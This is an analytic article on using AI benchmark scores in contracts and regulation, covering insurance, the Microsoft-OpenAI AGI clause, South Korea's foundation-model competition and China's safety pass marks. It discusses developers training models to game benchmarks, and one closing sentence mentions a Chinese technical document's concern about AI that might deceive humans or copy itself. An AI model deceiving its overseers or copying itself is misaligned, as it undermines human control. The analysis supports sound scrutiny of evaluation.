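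This leaves the client with considerable basis risk. A chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a year at a steady 95% accuracy makes 5,000 mistakes, and the policy covers none of them, however expensive any one is. If accuracy falls to 85%, the client may be covered even if most of the 15,000 mistakes are harmless.

The cost of a mistake is even harder to infer from a score when the system is an AI agent, which can take actions by itself, such as editing a database. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial one. They propose setting premiums from a record of the agent's actions and the value of the assets it can reach. Among simulated customers, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The simulated losses came from rules the researchers wrote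 themselves, because insurers have no claims history for AI agents yet. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting says, however, that the older kind of performance cover has produced claims experience.

Such policies are probably still a small part of the market. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reported that researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most insurers neither clearly cover AI losses nor exclude them.

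### Microsoft, OpenAI and the definition of AGI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI long provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a milestone much harder to define than accuracy. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute.

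Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the later versions. Under a 2023 agreement, according to press reports, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a popular product that falls well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn little from it. The test also required only that the systems be able to generate the profits, so the parties could argue over whether it was met before any money came in.

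In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first.

A panel can consider evidence that no test covers, and it can discount a high score if it suspects the developer trained for the test. But neither side can work out the panel's decision in advance, whereas TIPS investors could work out what would replace the missing October 2025 CPI. With so much money at stake, the companies would also have had good reason to fight over who sat on the panel.

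The panel arrangement lasted about six months. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Quartz (2026) and Willison both concluded that the companies no longer need to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The payments now depend on revenue and a fixed end date, so the contract protects neither company if AGI arrives earlier or later than that company expected.

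### Paying for software maintenance by a public coding score

A hypothetical firm wants an AI model to help maintain an old payroll system. It agrees to pay more for each new version of the model according to its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a public test of 1,865 programming tasks in several languages. The firm expects a typical new version to raise the score by 10 points and save £500,000 a year in maintenance, so it sets the price at £50,000 a point.

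Here L is the extra saving from the new version and I is the extra payment. The basis is L − I, the firm's profit or loss on the upgrade. Suppose that L and I both average £500,000 with a standard deviation of £200,000, and that their correlation is 0.5. The standard deviation of the basis is then

√(200,000² + 200,000² − 2 × 0.5 × 200,000²) = £200,000.

If the firm had agreed a fixed price of £500,000, its profit would also have had a standard deviation of £200,000, so paying by the score has not reduced its risk. The minimum-variance hedge ratio is 0.5. At that ratio the firm would pay a fixed £250,000 plus £25,000 a point, which would lower the standard deviation only to £173,000.

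Now suppose the contract pays a lump sum of £500,000 if the score rises by at least 10 points and nothing otherwise. The payment is a bad deal whenever the saving turns out to be less than £500,000. If L and I follow a joint normal distribution, the chance of this, given that the firm has to pay, is

arccos(ρ)/π,

with the angle in radians. For a correlation of 0.5 it is one third. The vendor has the same problem in reverse, because one third of the versions that miss the mark are worth more than £500,000 to the firm.

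| Correlation | Standard deviation of the basis, paying by the point | Chance that a lump sum buys a disappointing version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | £237,000 | 40% |
| 0.5 | £200,000 | 33% |
| 0.8 | £126,000 | 20% |

The correlation of 0.5 is a guess. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. A general ability that helps with many tasks could explain this and would favour a high correlation. But the models ranged from very small to very large, which makes any two tests agree more than they would for successive versions of one strong model. The study also did not cover coding.

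The amount the firm pays also depends on which test the contract names. SWE-bench Verified is an older test with 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. According to developers' own figures in *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on it and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6%, a difference of 6.4 points. On SWE-Bench Pro they score 80.0% and 69.2%, a difference of 10.8 points. At £50,000 a point, moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would cost the firm £320,000 on the first test and £540,000 on the second.

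### Coding scores and real work

A US export control directive unintentionally showed how much those 10.8 points mattered to working programmers. On 12 June 2026, it cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of the model's users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. She compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, to remove the effect of anything that changed for everyone at the same time. Her main measure was the merge rate, the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days.

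Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five other model upgrades, involving 1,208 developers, and found a change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who switched to a new model merged 2.4% more changes a week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%). The firm in the example would have paid £540,000 for an improvement that Hua could not distinguish from zero.

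Merging was a weak measure of value, though. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already merged 92.7% of their changes within a week, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model could have helped people attempt harder work or write cleaner code without changing the merge rate. Hua's results give a buyer no basis for a fixed price per point, but they also don't show that higher scores are worthless.

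In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) at the software company JetBrains tested something closer to the payroll example. Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, a tool for building websites. The researchers built three new tests from Django's code, in which a model had to write a missing function, finish a half-written one or repair a broken one. They ran these tests on models that other teams had trained to do well on SWE-bench. That training brought limited or no gains on the new tests, even though the code came from the same project.

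This is good evidence that a vendor can raise a score without much benefit to neighbouring tasks. It applies less clearly to the leading commercial models, because the specially trained models were fairly small and built for a narrow purpose. Shibaev and colleagues accept that recent general-purpose models have improved at many kinds of coding.

The test questions have faults too. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one leading model did not consistently solve. The auditors found serious problems with the tests or instructions in 59.4% of them (about 82). A model that scores 95% fails 25 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the faulty ones. Some of those passes may come from exposure to the solutions, which are public.

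*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 254 entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found that the results could no longer determine the order of the leading ones. Buyers often choose suppliers by these ranks, but a bonus for first place would depend largely on luck.

Coding tests are unusual in using real work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. The final selection was assessed by 29 experts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a buyer could seldom tell whether a gap between two models was more than chance. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed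 to.

Some of these percentages depend on judgment, and two experts who assessed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately. The review also predates most of the tests that vendors now advertise.

### Scores that only one developer reports

A buyer comparing vendors needs the same score from each. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

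The study left out technical documents, where developers may report more scores. Even so, a contract that relies on a vendor's announcements could easily lose its reference value when the next model comes out. Unlike a national statistics office, a vendor is free to highlight a different test, so it need not hide a bad result.

### Models and scores that change after signing

An AI model's score describes only the version tested, which the vendor can replace the next day. Shumaker's *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark* warns that vendors regularly update their models, switch to another company's model or change how the system finds information. If nobody repeats the test, the score in the contract can stay out of date indefinitely, while the CPI behind a TIPS payment is only about three months old.

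A repeat test can also mislead if the vendor changes the method. tianpan.co's *The Model Card Benchmark Whose Methodology Shifted* imagines a contract that requires 84% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The vendor reports 87% for its new model, but performance falls 2% on the buyer's own held-out test set. The vendor has met the contract, though part of the increase may come from easier rules. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. If the vendor starts allowing three independent attempts and counts the problem as solved if any succeeds, the model passes 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time without having improved.

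Published figures can also change within hours. OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, and Fortune's reporter Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Three of the figures moved as follows:

| | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of invented facts | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
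| GPT-5.6 Sol, rate of invented facts | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

A contract that required a rate of invented facts of no more than 3% would have rejected Astra at lunchtime, accepted it later that day and rejected it again the next day, as OpenAI changed its published scores. OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and test set-up, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, so they don't show that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone. But a vendor that publishes the scores used in its own contract is both a party to the contract and the administrator of the reference value, as Argentina was for its inflation-linked bonds.

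Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report gave barely any detail about the test for invented facts and didn't even give the number of questions. Without that number, a buyer can't calculate how much of a change in the score is due to chance.

Using the first published score, as TIPS do with the CPI, would stop a vendor's later edits from affecting a payment, but it would not settle which test set-up the parties meant. On ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark in the announcement, the organisation that runs the test measured Astra at 99.9% with a powerful set of software tools and at 63% with the standard set. A contract that named only "the ARC-AGI-3 score" could refer to either result, and the two differ by about 37 points.

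## South Korea's model competition and the index that scored it

South Korea's government uses AI test scores to help decide which companies get computing support. In August 2026 its Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated the team with the best result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, because that team had done worse in the rest of the evaluation. Less than three weeks later, a new version of the index lowered the scores of several leading models by ten points or more, although the models had not changed.

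### The project and its 95% target

The ministry launched its Independent AI Foundation Model project in 2025 to develop Korean models that could rival American and Chinese ones. The project's target was a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported that the project started with five teams, lost two in January 2026 and recruited a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place. In August the ministry cut the four teams to three.

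The surviving teams get more computing power each time. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, put the support at about 500 Nvidia B200 processors in late 2025, 768 in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half, with a budget of 40 billion won for each surviving team. A small scoring error can be very expensive, because a team that misses the cut by a fraction of a point loses all this support.

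The tests changed between the two rounds. In January, benchmarks were worth 40 of 100 points, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. They included a test from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, and 13 well-known international tests. LG AI Research earned 33.6 of the 40 points and won the round with 90.2 overall. For the second round the ministry adopted the Intelligence Index, and LG earned 20.6 of the 40 points. The two scores came from different tests, so the drop doesn't show that LG's model got worse.

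The ministry also had one requirement that no score could offset. It disqualified Naver Cloud in January for using parts of existing models without retraining them from scratch.

### The frontier moves during a round

A target set at 95% of the leading model's performance rises whenever someone releases a better model. When version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index came out in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below. By June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave the new leader, Claude Fable 5, a score of 64.9 on the same version. The best score had risen by about three points a month.

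Let F(t) be the best score at time t, and suppose that a team aims for 95% of the best score k months earlier. If it hits that target exactly, its score as a share of the current best is

0.95 × F(t − k)/F(t).

A team that aimed in January for 95% of the leader's score of 50, and reached that target in June when the leader scored 64.9, would have had only 0.95 × 50/64.9 = 73% of the leader's score. This is an indexation lag, but it does more harm than the lag in US inflation-protected bonds. Bondholders lose only if inflation speeds up, because they also receive the inflation from the three months before they bought. The Korean team gets no credit for earlier progress, so it falls behind by the frontier's full growth during the lag.

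The ministry describes its approach as a "moving target". It revises its goals every six months and agrees the criteria with the teams before each evaluation. This keeps the targets from becoming years out of date, but a team can still spend six months training a model to match a frontier that has since advanced. The ministry could instead measure the frontier on the day of the evaluation. Teams would then have to train without knowing the pass mark, and a rival's release in the final week could raise it enough to make them fail.

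"Leading" is also ambiguous. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) described a week in July when four of the ten highest-scoring models came out, while the top score stayed at 60. These launches would have changed a target based on the average score of the top ten models, but not one based on the single best model.

The 95% target also depends on whether unavailable models count. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 on 16 June, Fable 5 led with 60, but nobody could use it because of the US export directive that also affected Hua's study. The best available model was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. The target would have been 57 with Fable 5 as the leader and about 53 with Opus 4.8.

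None of the Korean teams came close to either figure. Motif scored highest of the four, at 47.4. In August the ministry ranked the teams against one another rather than using 95% as a pass mark.

### Motif's first place on the index and last place overall

The ministry at first withheld the scores. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* explained that after the first round, the ministry thought publicity had helped the top teams more than their scores justified and might have stigmatised the others. It released everything on 27 August, after Motif asked for the details and the other teams agreed. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, listed these results:

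| | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA test | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The ministry awarded a quarter of a point for each index point. Most reports rounded Motif's score to 47, which would give 11.75 points, but the exact score of 47.4 gives 11.85, or 11.9 after rounding. The other three scores, 37.4, 35.0 and 31.0, also fit this conversion.

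The scoring of the NIA test is harder to reconstruct. Upstage had the highest raw total, 732.4 against SK Telecom's 728.7, but SK Telecom got more points. A formula that used only the raw total and rewarded higher totals would have put Upstage ahead. The ministry may have given the test's subject areas different weights.

Proportional conversion made the index count for less than its nominal 25 points. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest score in the world in early August at 63, would have earned only 15.75 of the 25 points. The gap between the best and worst Korean teams was 4.1 points on the index and 5.0 points in the two user evaluations combined, although both parts were worth 25. Motif would have needed an index score of about 60, level with Fable 5, to catch LG if its other marks had stayed the same.

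A different conversion could have eliminated LG. If the ministry had given the best Korean score the full 25 points and scaled the others to match, the totals would have been 80.3 for SK Telecom, 80.2 for Upstage, 78.9 for Motif and 77.6 for LG.

The ministry could also have given full marks for matching a leading global model, in line with the project's 95% target. LG and Motif would have tied at about 75 points if full marks had required Opus 4.8's score of 56, but LG would have stayed ahead by half a point if they had required Fable 5's score of 60. The decision between them could therefore have depended on whether Fable 5, which was temporarily unavailable, counted as the leading model.

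### How the ranking depends on the weights

The weight of the index mattered as much as the conversion. Let A be a team's index score, R the percentage it earned of the other 75 points, and w the weight of the index. If the other parts keep their relative weights, the total is

wA + (1 − w)R.

Motif had A = 47.4 and R = 71.9, and LG had A = 31.0 and R = 81.6. Motif overtakes LG when 16.4w > 9.7(1 − w), that is, when w is above 37%, and takes first place when w is above 47%.

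| Weight of the index | First | Second | Third | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | SK Telecom, 77.7 | LG, 76.5 | Upstage, 76.3 | Motif, 69.4 |
| 25% (actual) | SK Telecom, 70.6 | Upstage, 69.9 | LG, 69.0 | Motif, 65.8 |
| 40% | SK Telecom, 63.4 | Upstage, 63.4 | Motif, 62.1 | LG, 61.4 |
| 50% | Motif, 59.6 | Upstage, 59.0 | SK Telecom, 58.7 | LG, 56.3 |

SK Telecom survives at all four weights, so its place was fairly secure. Whether LG or Motif survived depended on the choice of weights. That doesn't make the choice unfair, since the ministry had consulted the teams on the criteria and none objected to the final plan before the evaluation.

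The published scores suggest that the user evaluation determined the outcome, although the Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reported the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying it had not. Without the 25 points for user evaluation, Upstage would have had 51.8, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, and LG would have been eliminated. Removing any other line of the ministry's table leaves Motif last.

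Motif objected that users might have favoured famous names such as LG and SK Telecom over a start-up if they knew which company had made each model. Ministry officials said they had told users to judge the content, and both user panels had gone through checks for conflicts of interest. Neither measure rules out a preference for a familiar brand. Motif also came last on the NIA test, which brand names could hardly affect, but only 0.1 points behind LG. Hiding the companies' names from users would have been an easy way to settle the matter.

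There was also good reason not to rely on the index alone, since it tests models mainly in English and the government wanted models that Koreans would use. *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) described errors in trial versions released to the public. Motif's model garbled a line of the national anthem and mixed meaningless English words into it. Upstage's model invented lyrics when asked for the fourth verse. Both errors involve Korean ability, which the index hardly measures, though two anecdotes can't establish how good either model is at Korean.

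The expert panel considered factors further removed from test scores, including each team's development plans and contribution to the Korean AI industry. Kim (2026) noted in *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif’s Rejection* that because Motif had joined late, the panel gave it credit for the use of its earlier models. The three established teams could count only the use of models from the project.

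### Allegations about training for the tests

Before the results came out, online critics alleged that LG had tuned its K-EXAONE model for a particular Korean test set. Kim reported this as an allegation, not as proof of misconduct.

Motif faced criticism for buying datasets related to the Intelligence Index. It acknowledged the purchase but denied cramming for the tests, and pointed to consistently high scores in categories where the data would not have helped. Kim reported that SK Telecom and LG had not bought such data.

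The published results give Motif's defence some support. Motif had the highest accuracy of the four teams on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose questions are largely private. But a company can buy practice material that resembles a private test without seeing the test, and such practice may also teach useful skills. The scores alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Motif lost its place anyway, so the dispute did not affect who received the processors.

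The version of the index used in August offered limited protection against this kind of training. Artificial Analysis (2026) later announced that it had doubled the weight of private, held-out test sets to 40%, so they had made up only about a fifth of version 4.1.

### The index from version 4.0 to 5.0.1

Artificial Analysis revised the index repeatedly during 2026. The version history in Artificial Analysis' methodology records these main changes:

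| Version | Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Added tests of office work, factual knowledge and research physics; dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June | Upgraded three tests of AI agents; dropped IFBench |
| 4.1.1 | August | Changed the models that mark several tests |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, which test office work and reading long documents; dropped GPQA Diamond |
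| 4.3 | 7 September | Replaced a banking test with one of office automation; adopted a harder test of work in a computer terminal |
| 5.0 | 27 October | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR; revised three other tests |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded the physics test |

Saturation was the main reason for dropping tests. IFBench and GPQA Diamond, for example, no longer separated the leading models. The small differences that remain on a saturated test may come from faulty questions. A useful test can become saturated very quickly. CritPt, the physics test, was new in January, when VentureBeat reported a top score of 11.5%. By October, seven leading models could solve 30 of the 70 questions in its second version on all five attempts.

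The company also wanted to make gaming harder and to include more of the work that people pay for. Private tests made up 45% of version 4.3 and 60% of version 5.0. GDPval-AA, which has models produce documents and spreadsheets like those office workers make, was the largest component of the version Korea used, at 20%. Its weight fell to 10% in version 4.2, and version 5.0 dropped it.

These changes are sensible for a company that wants to help customers choose among today's models, but more awkward for anyone who has written the index into a contract. Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but then decided it had to catch up with the frontier. The changelog in its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* shows results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, version 4.2 on 4 September and version 4.3 on 7 September. By contrast,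 holders of UK index-linked gilts will have had about a decade to prepare for the RPI reform.

### A threshold of 60

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 when it announced version 4.1.1 of its index on 6 August. Most models' scores had changed by less than a point from version 4.1, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. But a month later, Opus 5 scored 51 on version 4.3. If a contract had required a score of at least 60, Opus 5 would have passed in August and failed in September. No model would have passed in September, because the highest score was 53.

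Random error could not explain a change this large. When version 4.0 came out, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index. That interval covers the variation from repeating the same tests, but not the effect of choosing different ones.

The score also depends on how much computing the model uses for each answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much per task. A contract therefore has to specify an effort setting as well as a version.

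### Why one linking factor cannot join two versions

Linking means joining an old and a new version of an index so that values from before and after the change can be compared. This is easy when statisticians only rebase a price index. If an index has risen from 250 to 275 and the statistics office resets the first value to 100, it divides every value by 2.5, so 275 becomes 110. Inflation is 10% on either scale, and any threshold in a contract can be divided by 2.5 too.

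An AI index gives each model its own score, and the score on the new version divided by the score on the old one differs from model to model:

| Model | Score on version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Score on version 4.3 | Linking factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | 0.75 |
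| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | 0.68 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | 0.62 |

The scores for Opus 5 and DeepSeek come from version 4.1.1, and the others from 4.1. Rounding matters little here, since the factor for Fable 5 must be at least 0.81 and the factor for MiMo at most 0.64.

Suppose a contract written under version 4.1 required a score of 45. The equivalent score on version 4.3 would be 37.5 using Fable 5's factor, 33.5 using Luna's and 27.9 using MiMo's. A vendor whose model scored 30 on version 4.3 would want MiMo's factor, and the buyer would want Fable 5's.

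Weaker models tend to lose a larger share of their scores when the administrator replaces easy material with hard. Version 5.0, for example, cut the physics test from 70 questions to 40 by removing the 30 that leading models could already solve. A strong model that solved all 30 of those and 28 of the other 40 would drop from 58/70 (83%) to 28/40 (70%), keeping 84% of its score. A weaker model that solved 20 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones would drop from 43% to 25%, keeping 58%.

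Two constants do better than one. A straight line through the results for MiMo and Fable 5 gives

new score = 1.333 × old score − 30.

This predicts Luna's score of 38 exactly and comes within two points for Terra and Sol. But it predicts 54 for Opus 5, which scored 51, and about 41 for DeepSeek, which scored 36.

A more flexible curve would still fail, because some models changed rank. Willison (2026) recorded on 17 August that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 53 on version 4.1.1 and Luna scored 52. On version 4.3, Luna was two points ahead. No formula that always gives a higher new score for a higher old one can match both results. The revision changed the mix of abilities that the index measured, and Luna was better at the new mix.

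With version 5.0, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 to 57, while GLM-5.3's fell to 32 from at least 42 on version 4.3.

These shifts also undermine a target stated as a percentage of the leader's score. On 7 June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) listed MiMo at 53.8 on version 4.0, which was 83% of Fable 5's score later that month. Although neither model had changed, MiMo's score was 70% of Fable 5's under version 4.1 and 52% under version 4.3. The harder tests may well have revealed a gap that the easier ones had hidden, in which case the 52% figure is more informative to a buyer than the 83% figure. But a team promised funding for staying above 75% would have lost it because the index was revised.

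The ministry avoided this problem within its August round by using the criteria Artificial Analysis announced in June. It can't compare the next round with the August round unless it runs the old tests again or finds a way to link the two rounds' scores. Lee reported in August that the ministry had not yet decided how to score the third round and would consult the three remaining teams.

### How the Epoch index puts different tests on one scale

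The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a different approach to linking. Where the Intelligence Index averages scores on a fixed list of tests, Epoch AI estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. A model's score should be close to 0% on a test that is far too hard for it and close to 100% on one that is far too easy, with a roughly straight rise in between. An S-shaped curve has these properties:

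expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model should get half the marks.

Suppose a = 1 for two tests, and the easier one has D = 0. Model X takes only the easier test and scores 73%, which gives C = 1. Model Y scores 88% on it, which gives C = 2, and 50% on the harder test, which must therefore have D = 2. Model Z takes only the harder test and scores 73%, so its capability is C = 3. X and Z have no test in common, but Y's results show that they are two units apart. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 95% on the easier test.

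This lets Epoch AI drop or add a test without starting a new scale, as long as enough models have taken both the old and new tests. It uses many overlapping results, so one unusual model like Y has less influence. A saturated test does little harm, because the curve is almost flat near 100% and small differences there are weak evidence of capability.

Epoch AI adjusts raw multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options, a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75 = 60%. It also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the highest possible score. A model that got 40% therefore counts as 40/57 = 70%. For some older tests, the index uses figures that developers reported themselves.

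### What the Epoch scale can and cannot support

The scale has no natural zero, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and may revisit these values as new models and tests are added.

A target of 95% of the leader's score is therefore meaningless on this index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 87% of GPT-5's score, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, that figure would fall to 60% (30/50). A contract could instead require a model to score within a set number of points of the leader. Subtracting 100 from every score would not change that gap, although multiplying every score by a constant would.

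A model's estimated capability can also change after a contract has used it for a payment, because each new set of scores helps determine how hard the tests were. US inflation-protected bonds avoid this problem by always using the first published CPI. The parties to an AI contract could likewise use the first published Epoch score, but they would then be comparing a new estimate with an old one from a slightly different scale.

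The index's larger limitation is that it represents every ability with one number. If one model is better at coding and another at Korean, the index ranks them according to whichever tests carry more information in the data. It can't reproduce a case like Luna and DeepSeek, which changed places when the mixture of tests changed. Epoch AI calls its work "just an early attempt" at stitching tests together, and wants better ways to ensure that scores are comparable in the first place.

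Artificial Analysis now publishes its own linked series, the Progress Index, which it launched alongside version 5.0. It estimates the series with item response theory, the family of methods that Epoch AI's model resembles, so that customers can compare models released years apart. The Progress Index is separate from the Intelligence Index, so it does not help the parties to a contract that names the Intelligence Index.

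A linked scale can rank models correctly even when the distances between them are wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) combines 4,605 test scores into a measure of quality and uses it to estimate how fast AI prices were falling for a given quality. When Zhu left out the tests that models might have seen during training, the ranking of models barely changed, with a score of 0.998 where 1 means no change. But the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, enough to change the calculated price level by a factor of about 1.6 after one year. Leaving out those tests would hardly affect a prize for the best model, but it could greatly change a payment based on the number of points between two models.

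## Legal pass marks for generative AI in China

Test scores help decide which companies get processors in South Korea and whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public in China. The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The company writes the questions, runs the test and reports the result, and regulators then run tests of their own.

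### Filing, registration and who runs the tests

"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. The binding rules are the Interim Measures of 2023, which require a safety assessment and a filing for generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies use the standard to prepare that filing, so Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, thought a 2024 draft might become binding in practice. Companies may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but people in the industry said almost none did.

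The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* sets out the procedure for filing a large model. The company assesses its own model, then sends the provincial internet regulator a safety report, its test questions, a list of blocked keywords and test accounts. The provincial regulator checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company adjusts it in response to the regulator's comments and applies again. If it passes, the national regulator reviews the documents and the model again before issuing a filing number.

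An app that just calls a filed model needs only a local registration, for which the Guangzhou guide requires no safety report. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An app can give the model new instructions and data, so the model's score may be a poor guide to the app. The police ministry warned in December that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety, and that app operators must carry out their own assessments, according to Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026).

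### What a service has to score

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the full list of risks. Eight concern political and other banned content, such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and the last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

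Appendix B describes three tests:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each check |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The company should update its questions at least once a month. The questions that the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and geography, as well as gender and health. Including them prevents the simplest kind of gaming, because a model that refused everything would give few unsafe answers but would fail this test.

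The bank sizes and pass marks come from TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260-003 required three separate checks of 1,000 answers, by people, keywords and an AI classifier. The new standard combines the keyword and classifier checks. It also moves the test methods, including the refusal percentages, into an appendix marked "for reference", but keeps the 90% mark in the main text.

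TC260-003 gave companies some leeway on its numerical requirements. A company that missed a requirement could explain why, describe its plan to meet it, and report partial compliance. But TC260-003 also told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological weapons. Bit Wise found that the 2024 draft dropped this passage, and the list of 31 risks does not mention these dangers.

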